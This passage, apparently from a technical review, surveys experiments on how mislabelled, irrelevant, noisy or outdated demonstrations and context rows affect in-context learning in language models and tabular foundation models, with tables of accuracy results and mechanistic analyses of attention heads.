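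The formula leaves out a third possibility, that the labels are unreliable. A model that allows for this should make less certain predictions when the labels are random, as Kossen and colleagues' models did.

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared consistent and random label errors in GPT-J. With 40 demonstrations, accuracy fell by 28 points when the labels followed a consistent wrong rule, such as "sport" for every vegetable. It fell by 15 points with random labels, and by 12 when half the labels were correct and half followed the wrong rule. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that the rule prescribed. It was copying the error, which is worse than confusion because more examples of the same error make copying more likely.

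*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives another reason not to treat the two tests as equivalent. Zamba2 and Mamba2, two small models that don't rely purely on attention, gained only marginally from correctly labelled demonstrations. Yet both learned the new rule when the researchers flipped the labels and scored the answers by the flipped rule. A model that can learn from labels can therefore still benefit little from correct ones, because they add little to what it has already learned.

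### Where false labels take effect

Halawi and colleagues also examined at which layers false demonstrations change the answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to the output of an earlier layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. They tested 11 models on 14 ordinary datasets and one artificial one, with up to 40 demonstrations for most models.

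Correct and incorrect demonstrations gave similar accuracy in the early layers, then their results diverged sharply within a few layers. In GPT-J, the divergence occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, correct demonstrations generally continued to improve the answer, while incorrect ones made it worse.

Switching off the later layers could therefore raise accuracy when the labels were wrong:

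| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which each assign their own weights to earlier text. In GPT-J, removing only the late heads helped as much as removing whole layers, so attention to the demonstrations probably caused most of the damage. In GPT-NeoX, removing whole layers helped only a little, and removing only the late heads slightly reduced accuracy. GPT-J is therefore the clearest case but may not be typical.

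The researchers looked for individual heads that copied false labels. They scored each head by how much more it attended to the labels of demonstrations from the query's own class than to the labels of other classes. Using only the artificial dataset, they chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and consistently wrong demonstrations by an average of 38.9% on the other 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations hardly changed, and removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

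This is good evidence that the five heads contribute to the error, but removing them left most of the gap. When half the labels were correct, removing them narrowed the gap by only 15% on average and widened it on some datasets. Ordinary labelling errors are usually a minority, so even 15% may overstate the benefit in practice. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping early often improved accuracy when the demonstrations were correct, so false labels don't cause all of the harm in later layers.

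Later work supports parts of this account. According to Halawi and colleagues, a follow-up by Belrose and colleagues used a more refined version of the logit lens and found the same pattern in additional models. The follow-up is not fully independent, because Halawi and Steinhardt helped write it.

Wrong labels may also do harm even when no attention head copies them into the answer. According to *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025), demonstrations help a model discard information that the task doesn't require. Mismatched labels weakened this process in prompts with eight demonstrations, which could reduce the benefit of the demonstrations.

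### Prompts with many demonstrations

Longer prompts let researchers test whether a model given many rows averages out label errors or learns them. The outcome depends on whether the wrong labels agree with one another.

Consistently flipped labels give the clearest evidence that demonstrations can teach a model a new labeling. With enough demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on flipped labels approached its accuracy on the original ones. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed substantially more demonstrations to follow flipped sentiment labels on financial sentences than to take on a persona. Shorter prompts may not be enough to teach flipped labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did badly when the researchers swapped "yes" and "no", while methods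 that also updated the model's weights did significantly better.

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek and colleagues (2024) replaced the outputs in a growing share of the demonstrations with outputs from other, randomly chosen demonstrations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. Performance held up well while fewer than 25% of the demonstrations were altered, then declined notably. The decline was worse for translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe, probably because the models had less prior knowledge of them. Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* that noisy annotations can also harm text generation in shorter prompts.

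The 25% threshold isn't a general safety limit. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters ten demonstrations similar to each query, drawn from a pool with a known share of wrong labels. They also tried ways of repairing the labels, but without any repair the accuracies were:

| Wrong labels in the pool | Paraphrases | Film reviews, five classes | Hateful tweets |
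|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.3% | 49.8% | 71.4% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 47.2% | 69.7% |
| 20% | 69.1% | 49.0% | 67.5% |
| 30% | 66.9% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 43.5% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

With 20% wrong labels, the drop was about one point on two of the tasks but nearly four on the tweets. With 40% wrong labels, it was between 6 and 15 points. Chance also matters with only ten demonstrations. If each label is independently wrong with probability 0.2, about 3% of prompts will have at least as many wrong labels as right ones. With 100 demonstrations, almost none will.

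This calculation gives a reason to expect scattered errors to average out in longer prompts, but Baek and colleagues didn't test it directly. They varied the share of wrong outputs, whereas a direct test would keep that share fixed at, say, 20% and increase the number of demonstrations. They also didn't use models from 2025 or 2026, so their threshold may not apply to newer models.

Adding rows can also reduce performance. In Baek and colleagues' experiments without added noise, performance generally began to decline once the demonstrations filled more than about 25% of the available context. They reached the longest prompts by repeating demonstrations, so repetition may explain some of the decline. Still, adding thousands of rows to offset a few errors could reduce performance more than the errors themselves would.

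When a language model writes the labels, the errors are unlikely to be random, because a model tends to mislabel the same kinds of input repeatedly. Gu, Zou and colleagues report in *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* that earlier methods using such labels did well with a few demonstrations but generally didn't scale to many. Their own method outperformed prompts with true labels, but it includes a step for selecting demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that long prompts average out a model's labelling errors.

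The overall share of wrong labels can also be misleading when errors cluster, as with the clerk who misread a batch of similar loan files. Those files might make up only 5% of the table, well below Baek and colleagues' threshold, yet be the ones most like the applicant's. Adding more of the same clerk's files would make the false pattern look better supported. None of the long-prompt experiments tested clustered errors, which are common wherever one person or one rule labels similar cases.

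## Experiments that add irrelevant or ill-suited material to prompts

A prompt can lower accuracy even when every statement and label in it is correct. In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Freda Shi and colleagues, 2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into the query, a school arithmetic problem, and accuracy fell substantially. Later experiments have put unhelpful material inside the demonstrations, chosen demonstrations that don't suit the query, or placed unrelated text before the question.

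### Correct demonstrations that mislead

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every label correct. Their main test used 32 demonstrations per prompt from SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews. For example, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and changed the label from positive to negative. They then tested 15 models on unedited sentences, averaging over 100 random draws. As a control, they replaced the demonstration sentences with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models.

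| Model | No demonstrations | Ordinary | Half edited | All edited | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
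| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

When every demonstration was edited, 12 of the 15 models did worse than with no demonstrations. Some of these shortfalls are trivial. The scores without demonstrations are consistent with a test set of about 110 sentences, so each sentence is worth about 0.9 points. The large losses were mostly in small models, although Llama 2 70B lost more than Llama 2 13B. When only half the demonstrations were edited, no model lost more than 5 points compared with ordinary demonstrations.

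Most models performed much better with the neutral facts, so a lack of useful demonstrations does not fully explain the harm done by the edited sentences. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models learn to reverse sentiment and then apply that rule to ordinary sentences. A model that relies on individual words would get "wonderful" paired with "negative", much as it would from a mislabelled row. An edited sentence counts as a distractor row because its label is correct, but it may do harm in the same way as a wrong label.

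The edited demonstrations were often useful for edited queries. Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% on those queries without demonstrations, 48.0% with ordinary ones and 88.7% with edited ones. The ordinary demonstrations, which had helped on ordinary sentences, lowered its score by more than 45 points. But matching the demonstrations to the query didn't always work. Gemma 4 2B scored 46.1% on edited queries with ordinary demonstrations and only 28.8% with edited ones, which is far enough below 50% to mean that it was systematically reversing the sentiment.

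The worst position for the edited demonstrations also differed between models. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 70.1% when they came first. This agrees with Kossen and colleagues' finding that later labels have more influence. Llama 3.1 8B instead scored higher when the edited ones came last (92.8%) than when they came first (85.2%).

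Demonstrations can also be correct and relevant but fail to show what the task is. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", which fit both a rule that gives the capital and one that gives the largest city. Adding more pairs that fit both rules doesn't change the odds between them, but "Australia → Sydney" rules out the capital.

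Tong and colleagues measured how much ambiguous demonstrations hurt performance on two tasks, naming a sport for a country and naming a person for a company. With eight demonstrations that pointed to a single rule, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.2% on sports and 84.5% on people. With eight ambiguous ones, it scored 20.2% and 64.8%. The gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations grew from two to eight. A check for wrong labels wouldn't flag the ambiguous demonstrations.

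### Separating length from content

Qiu and colleagues' edits to the film reviews barely changed the length of the prompt, so length can't explain the losses. It could explain losses in many other experiments, where adding or swapping demonstrations also changes how much text the model has to process.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. The demonstrations were correct worked solutions that the model had produced earlier. Replacing three random solutions with the three most similar to the query cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The similar solutions were much longer and came from a pool of harder problems, which the model had solved on some attempts and failed on others. Using only one of them returned the prompt to its former length and raised accuracy to 68.5%.

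| Demonstrations | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Gave a demonstration's answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | – |
| 3 random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

The last column shows that, with three retrieved solutions, the model usually answered one of the demonstration problems instead of the query. These responses made up about 87% of its errors. Among the remaining responses, 74% were correct, compared with 80% for three random solutions. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answering the wrong problem, and only a small part from worse mathematics.

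The recovery at matched length suggests that the content of the retrieved solutions was not the main cause. But cutting three solutions to one also gave the model fewer problems to confuse with the query. A cleaner test would shorten the three retrieved solutions, or lengthen the three random ones to 11,000 tokens. Even at the shorter length, prompts with demonstrations scored 19 points below the prompt without them.

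The collapse wasn't general either. On the same mathematics problems, Gemma 4 scored 67.7% without demonstrations, 77.9% with random ones and 74.1% with retrieved ones. It often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the demonstrations may have helped mainly by showing that format.

Zhang and colleagues tested length more directly with near-ideal demonstrations. They paraphrased 318 of the problems so that each query had a demonstration with the same underlying solution. One such demonstration worked clearly better than no demonstrations or unrelated ones. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating the ideal demonstration or by adding unrelated ones. Both changes helped at first, but eventually accuracy fell below the level without demonstrations. The repeated version contains nothing irrelevant, so length or repetition alone can do harm, though the experiment doesn't separate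 the two.

Experiments usually separate the effect of which rows are chosen from the effect of how many by using a matched random control, a context of the same size drawn at random. For language models, the control has to match in tokens as well as rows. The two three-solution prompts contained the same number of demonstrations, but one was nearly three times as long as the other.

### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

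In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show that irrelevant text can do harm without suggesting a rival answer. They put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in a model's logit for "Berlin", its score before softmax converts scores to probabilities.

| Text placed before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
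| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the scores of all other words stay the same, a drop of 2.3 divides the odds of "Berlin" by about 10. In this example, a true sentence about computers does almost as much damage as a false statement about Germany. The sentence about France concerns a different country but still works as a demonstration, multiplying the odds by about 6.

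To find out how this happens, Kukreja and colleagues compared the internal calculations of five models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with and without irrelevant text. By their measure, the irrelevant text left the models' internal information about the subject of the question effectively unchanged. It affected a small set of attention heads that bring information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. These heads gave part of their attention to the irrelevant text, and passed on more about computers and less from the question. They supported the correct answer less, mostly because of the weaker contribution from the question.

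This resembles the dilution by distractor rows in the one-layer example. When the researchers compared irrelevant text with matched filler, the heads still promoted distracting words more strongly after the irrelevant text, but much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared. Some of the weakening may therefore come from adding text of any kind.

They next blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model predicted the answer. They chose the heads using simple factual questions and kept the same set for four other tasks: Freda Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, a second set of arithmetic problems, questions about several Wikipedia passages, and medical questions with extra research abstracts. Blocking the heads recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, with a range of 48.5% to 63.3% across tasks. If irrelevant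 text had cut accuracy from 80% to 60%, a 57% recovery would raise it to about 71%.

Blocking a broader set of 20 heads recovered only 30.5%, probably because some of them also help the model use relevant context. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, which suggests that nearly all the damage passes through that point. It isn't a practical defence because it requires already knowing which text is irrelevant.

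Blocking the heads avoids the second run, but someone still has to mark which part of the prompt is context, and the method doesn't distinguish relevant material from irrelevant material. The distracting material in all four tasks was ordinary text, so it is unclear whether the same heads are responsible when the distraction is a labelled row.

### Flips hidden by average accuracy

All the results so far are changes in average accuracy or in the score of one answer. Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and irrelevant text makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, its accuracy is still 80%.

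| | Correct with the text | Wrong with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the text | 75 | 5 |
| Wrong without the text | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy is 80% with and without the added text, but the text changed ten answers and made one in sixteen of the originally correct ones wrong.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such flips in eight models. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. For each question, they collected 20 answers with the made-up words and 20 without to estimate how much the words changed the chance of a correct answer.

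They summarised these changes in two ways. Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. In the example with 100 questions, instability is 10 points. Worst-tail degradation is 50 points, because five of the ten worst questions go from correct to wrong and the other five don't change.

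The results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, show how little the average reveals:

| Model | Accuracy without the words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

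A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the worst tenth of questions would show a loss even if the made-up words had no effect. The table shows the loss after subtracting this chance effect, which the researchers estimated from the model's answers to prompts without those words.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a question's fragility for one model didn't help predict its fragility for another. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but the link was modest, and uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt.

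Zhang and colleagues also tested other kinds of irrelevant context on GPT-5.4. The kind most like a prompt full of distractor rows was a history of 20 other questions and answers from the same benchmark. It caused more instability than made-up words, random tokens or web pages on both benchmarks where they compared the types. Length also made a difference, although even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect. For GPT-5.5, worst-tail degradation stopped growing at about 100 tokens.

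Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step before answering reduced its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from medium to high brought no further reduction.

Flips can also go mostly in one direction while accuracy barely changes. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) added unrelated sentences to yes-or-no questions about images. On one benchmark, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose by only 0.1 points although 9.0% of its answers changed, because the changes corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, roughly 4.5% each. But the share of "yes" answers fell by 7.9 points, so nearly all the flips must have been from "yes" to "no", about 8.4% of answers against 0.6% in the other direction. On a test where most of the correct answers were "yes", the same shift could have lowered accuracy noticeably.

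Wang and colleagues found a simple formula that describes these shifts well. Let m₀ be the log of the odds of "yes" against "no" without the extra text, and m₁ the same quantity with it. Then

m₁ ≈ a·m₀ + b

For LLaVA on this benchmark, a was 0.54 and b was −1.08. A "yes" with a probability of 82% has m₀ = 1.5, which becomes 0.54 × 1.5 − 1.08 = −0.27, so the probability falls to 43% and the answer flips to "no". A "yes" with a probability of 98% falls to about 75%, so the answer stays "yes". The flips were concentrated among answers that had been close to even odds. Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking factor a to the attention that the extra text takes from the original input, and the constant b to the extra text's own contribution.

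How a prompt introduces the text can matter more than the text itself. When the prompt described the same unrelated sentences as possibly related to the image, the share of changed answers on this benchmark rose from 4.3% to 42.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B, but only from 9.0% to 9.8% for LLaVA.

### Clutter that models ignore

In some experiments, large amounts of unneeded material did almost no harm. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables as text and included the correct label as an extra column in both the labelled and query rows. The model only had to find this column among up to 60 others and copy it. It scored at or near the maximum at most table widths, with no loss at 60 columns.

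Claude did badly when it couldn't copy the answer from the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki took 31 datasets and replaced the columns in each with random mixtures of those columns, varying the number of mixtures. As the number of columns grew, Claude's accuracy fell, while eight conventional methods held steady or improved. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. Its accuracy also dropped quickly on artificial tables with two features when the researchers spread those features over as many as 64 columns, even though this added no irrelevant information. Claude could therefore read wide tables and pick out one column, but it couldn't combine many columns into a prediction.

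Adding irrelevant numbers to arithmetic demonstrations had mixed effects. Qiu and colleagues added details such as the weight of some marbles to problems that asked only how many there were, and left the worked solutions unchanged. With all 16 demonstrations altered, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The 13B model stayed at about 56%, and the 70B model rose from 53.4% to 55.9%. But on simple problems, the 70B model lost more than six points while the 13B model lost none, so size alone doesn't explain which models can ignore irrelevant numbers.

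Another experiment added irrelevant facts to logic puzzles and shuffled the order of the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its 53.0% without demonstrations. Qwen3.5 27B hardly changed, going from 87.1% to 86.6%.

The useful material stands out more clearly in the harmless cases than in the harmful ones. A column that matches the label in every row gives the model a single strong signal, so the other columns are unlikely to affect its predictions much. The worked solutions in the arithmetic demonstrations use only the relevant numbers, which may show a capable model what to ignore. When the model must predict from many weakly informative columns, nothing marks the useful material this clearly.

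The experiments also differ in whether the extra material gives the model something else to do. The edited film reviews suggest a reversed rule, and the long mathematics solutions contain other problems it could answer. Made-up words do neither, and their average effect was usually small, although they still flipped answers that were already uncertain. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies varied both the strength of the useful signal and the strength of the distraction in one experiment.

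Distractor rows in a table are more like the harmful cases. The lender's customer with an income of 310 appears in the same format as the useful customers and has a label that the model could give to the applicant. Only the values in the row show that this customer is a poor guide.

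## Experiments that add random noise to tabular contexts

Tabular foundation models often use hundreds or thousands of context rows, so random errors are more likely to cancel out than in a prompt with 16 demonstrations. Researchers have tested how much this helps by adding errors to real and artificial tables.

### Wrong labels in real data

Qu and colleagues tested models with up to 50% random labels on six binary datasets from TabArena, a benchmark of real tables. They chose the datasets with the highest AUC in earlier tests, assuming that the original labels contained little noise. As they added noise, TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods such as CatBoost, which combine many decision trees fitted to the table. On tables this clean, however, the features almost determine the label, so it takes heavier noise to reverse a prediction than it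 would on tables with weaker patterns.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Network Classifier*, Nawaz, Ahmad and Khan (2025) compared TabPFN with seven conventional classifiers on 15 public datasets with two classes. They added label noise at levels from 1% to 30% and measured accuracy and AUC. TabPFN was the most resilient, and random forests were moderately robust. Boosting methods, which build each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, were the least robust, probably because mislabelled rows look like errors and later trees fit the wrong labels.

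Noise can even improve TabPFN's performance relative to other methods. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on tables of embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained network produces from images, text or audio. With clean labels and full-length vectors, it almost never beat the best conventional classifier on ten-class tasks. With 20% label noise and at least 50 examples per class, it won 53% to 80% of the comparisons. A win rate is relative, though, so it can rise while TabPFN's own accuracy falls.

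Tabular foundation models also differ from one another. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, the model family that includes TabICLv2, on a dataset of network traffic. The models had to tell attacks from harmless traffic using 2,000 context rows, half of each kind. The researchers relabelled a growing share of the attack rows as harmless and measured accuracy on 1,000 other rows:

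| Flipped labels | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |

At 20%, the standard deviation over five trials was 0.3 points for TabPFN-2.5 and 7.3 points for TabICL, so TabICL's results varied widely between trials in a way its average doesn't show. The study trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on clean labels, so it doesn't show how a tree method would have performed with the same errors.

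All the flips changed attack labels to harmless, which makes them more damaging than the same number of flips split between both classes. If the 20% refers to the whole context, as in another of the paper's tests, 400 of the 1,000 attack rows had the wrong label. Only about 60% of the rows most like a new attack would then have the right label, compared with 80% if the flips had affected both classes equally. With a majority that small, it matters which rows are flipped, which would fit TabICL's wide spread. If the 20% refers only to the attack rows, the majority would still be 80%, and TabICL's loss would be harder to explain.

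### The claim of noise immunity

The most favourable results come from Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*. They generated artificial tables with 6,000 rows and 16 columns, of which two carried information about the label and 14 held random numbers. They flipped up to 35% of the labels, and TabPFN's AUC did not visibly fall. They then repeated the test with three variations on the data:

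| Artificial data | AUC at 5% wrong labels | AUC at 20% | AUC at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters of rows per class | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Classes closer together | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.924 |

The test labels must have stayed clean, because flipping 35% of them as well would have limited the AUC to about 0.65.

These are the highest noise levels of the five studies once all of them are on the same scale:

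| Study | Highest level reported | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 50% random labels, two classes | About 25% |
| Nawaz and colleagues | 30% noise, two classes | 30% if flipped, 15% if replaced at random |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% noise, ten classes | 20% if always changed to another class, 18% if replaced at random |
| Nassiri and colleagues | 20% flipped, attack rows only | 20% of the context, or 10% if counted among attack rows |
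| Hu and Ghelichi | 35% flipped, two classes | 35% |

Even so, the model was not immune to the noise. In the data with two clusters per class, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.967, so the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order rose by half, from 2.2% to 3.3%.

The tables were also easy to classify. In the main test, each class formed a single bell-shaped cluster, the boundary depended on only two columns, and the model had 6,000 rows from which to find it. Hu and Ghelichi didn't run any other classifier on the same tables, so a much simpler method might have done as well. They acknowledge that the findings need testing on real data.

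AUC also doesn't measure one of the main effects of random flips, which is to pull probabilities towards one half, as random replacement does. With 35% of the labels flipped, a true probability of 99% becomes about 65%, and 1% becomes about 35%. The order of the rows by probability stays the same, so a model that learned these new probabilities perfectly would keep its AUC. But for a row with a true probability of 99%, the expected log loss would rise from 0.06 to 0.44. A lender who approves only applicants with at least a 90% predicted chance of repaying would approve nobody.

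Hu and Ghelichi didn't measure log loss, but there is a reason to expect this effect. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), the query labels in pretraining come from the same process as the context labels. The network therefore learns to predict recorded labels, including their errors. A prediction of 65% is correct for the next recorded label but much too low for the true label.

A separate experiment tested TabPFN on up to 512 columns, with 1,500 rows and almost no label noise. Two columns were still informative, and adding hundreds of random ones made little difference. When the classes were closer together, the AUC fell from 0.888 with 8 columns to 0.875 with 512. Replacing up to 128 of the random columns with transformed copies of the informative ones also barely changed the AUC, although the copies drew attention away from the originals.

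These experiments don't test distractor rows. A random column is useless for every query, and all 1,500 labelled rows provide evidence of that, but a model has to judge a row's relevance separately for each query.

Hu and Ghelichi found that TabPFN gave far more attention to the informative columns than to the random ones, even with 35% wrong labels. In the data with the classes closer together, the ratio of attention on informative columns to attention on random ones fell from about 110 with 5% wrong labels to 57 with 35%. They suggest that the model gives less weight to unreliable labels, but again, attention between columns can't show how much weight each mislabelled row received.

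### Why random errors cancel out

The pull towards one half also makes patterns harder to detect. Flipping a share ρ of the labels shrinks the distance between a row's probability and one half by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. The random error in an average over n rows shrinks with √n, so where the classes overlap heavily, detecting the same pattern takes about

1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

times as many rows. With 25% wrong labels, the highest level in Qu and colleagues' test, this is a factor of 4. With 35%, it is about 11, so 6,000 noisy rows are worth roughly 540 clean ones. That is still plenty for a boundary in two columns, but 16 noisy demonstrations would be worth fewer than two clean ones.

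A large table also makes a majority vote very reliable. If 100 nearby rows have the same true label and each recorded label has a 35% chance of being wrong, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Those 100 rows are less than 2% of a 6,000-row table. As with smaller votes, the majority can be wrong when errors cluster near the query row. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, errors placed near class boundaries lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.843, a slightly larger loss than XGBoost's.

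Having many rows helps only if the model averages over them instead of copying the nearest one. Pretraining on noisy tables should encourage averaging, as the theory and the small transformers suggested. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), the description of TabPFN's original generator shows where the noise enters. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on its parents and a noise term:

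zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ)

It draws new values of ε for every row, passes them through the network, and picks some variables as features and another as the target. Two rows with the same visible features can therefore have different targets. *TabClustPFN* (2026) adds that the noise in TabPFN's tables is heteroskedastic, meaning its size varies across the data.

TabICLv2's generator makes tables noisy by leaving out some underlying variables and by drawing some categories from probabilities instead of assigning them by a fixed rule. It does not add Gaussian noise to each variable. Qu and colleagues removed tables in which the features had no connection to the target or a simple tree model could not beat a constant guess, so the network rarely trained on tables whose features could not predict the target. This filter removed about 35% of the classification tables in the first stage of pretraining.

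None of these descriptions mentions randomly flipping labels after they are assigned. Noise added before a program divides a numerical target into classes mostly changes the labels of rows near a class boundary, while the experiments also mislabelled rows far from any boundary. The tolerance in the experiments therefore seems to extend somewhat beyond the kind of noise in pretraining.

It is still unclear how much of this tolerance comes from the pretraining tables. Hu and Ghelichi regard their explanation as a hypothesis and say a decisive test would require pretraining similar models on tables from different generators. The network's design probably matters too. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) compared a standard tabular model with one whose layers share the same weights. With 20% label noise, the standard model was more accurate on all ten datasets. On a diabetes dataset, it went from 1.9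 points behind on clean data to 4.5 points ahead. But on a vehicle dataset, its lead shrank from 31.2 to 19.4 points, so noise did not consistently widen the gap.

### Random errors in feature values

Corrupted rows have received less attention than mislabelled ones. In *Out in the Wild*, Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) added errors to 67 real datasets and examined the vectors that TabPFN produced for the query rows. They altered 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows, and about a fifth of the columns. Some errors removed values, some multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, and others swapped categories within a column. In the lender's table, recording an income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would multiply the number by 1,000.

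Errors changed the vectors of clean query rows as well as corrupted ones. The vectors of clean query rows changed more as the share of corrupted rows grew. Those of corrupted query rows changed a lot even at 10% corruption, and only slightly more at higher levels. In most of the tests, cleaning only the context brought the vectors closer to their original values.

A changed vector doesn't necessarily change the prediction, so Papastergios and Gounaris also trained a simple linear classifier to separate the classes using the vectors. Missing or wrongly scaled values in the context generally left the classes of clean query rows as easy to separate as before, but swapped categories made them harder to separate. This is probably because a swapped category still looks plausible, whereas a missing value or an income a thousand times too high is obvious. A related problem in outlier detection is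 that unrecognised outliers can contaminate a context meant to contain only normal cases.

*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's own tabular model, describes a test with numerical targets that varied the type of noise in artificial tables while keeping the causal structure, functions and signal-to-noise ratio the same. Xiaomi's model kept a substantial lead over its rivals across noise types, but that lead does not show how much accuracy the model itself lost.

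### Outdated rows

A row can also mislead because it is old. Suppose a lender's customers with moderate debt used to repay, but many similar customers now default because interest rates have risen. The old records are accurate, but they have the same effect as mislabelled rows when used to predict whether a new applicant will repay. They are all biased in the same direction, so averaging over more of them doesn't help.

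Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, measured the effect with rows that arrived one at a time. The model predicted each new row, and the row then became available for the context with its true label. In one test, TabICLv2 always used the same number of recent rows, but the researchers updated its context at different intervals. Less frequent updates made the rows older without reducing their number:

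| Task | Update after every row | Every 10 rows | Every 100 rows | Every 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at a weather station | 81.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Household, from its electricity use | 90.6% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
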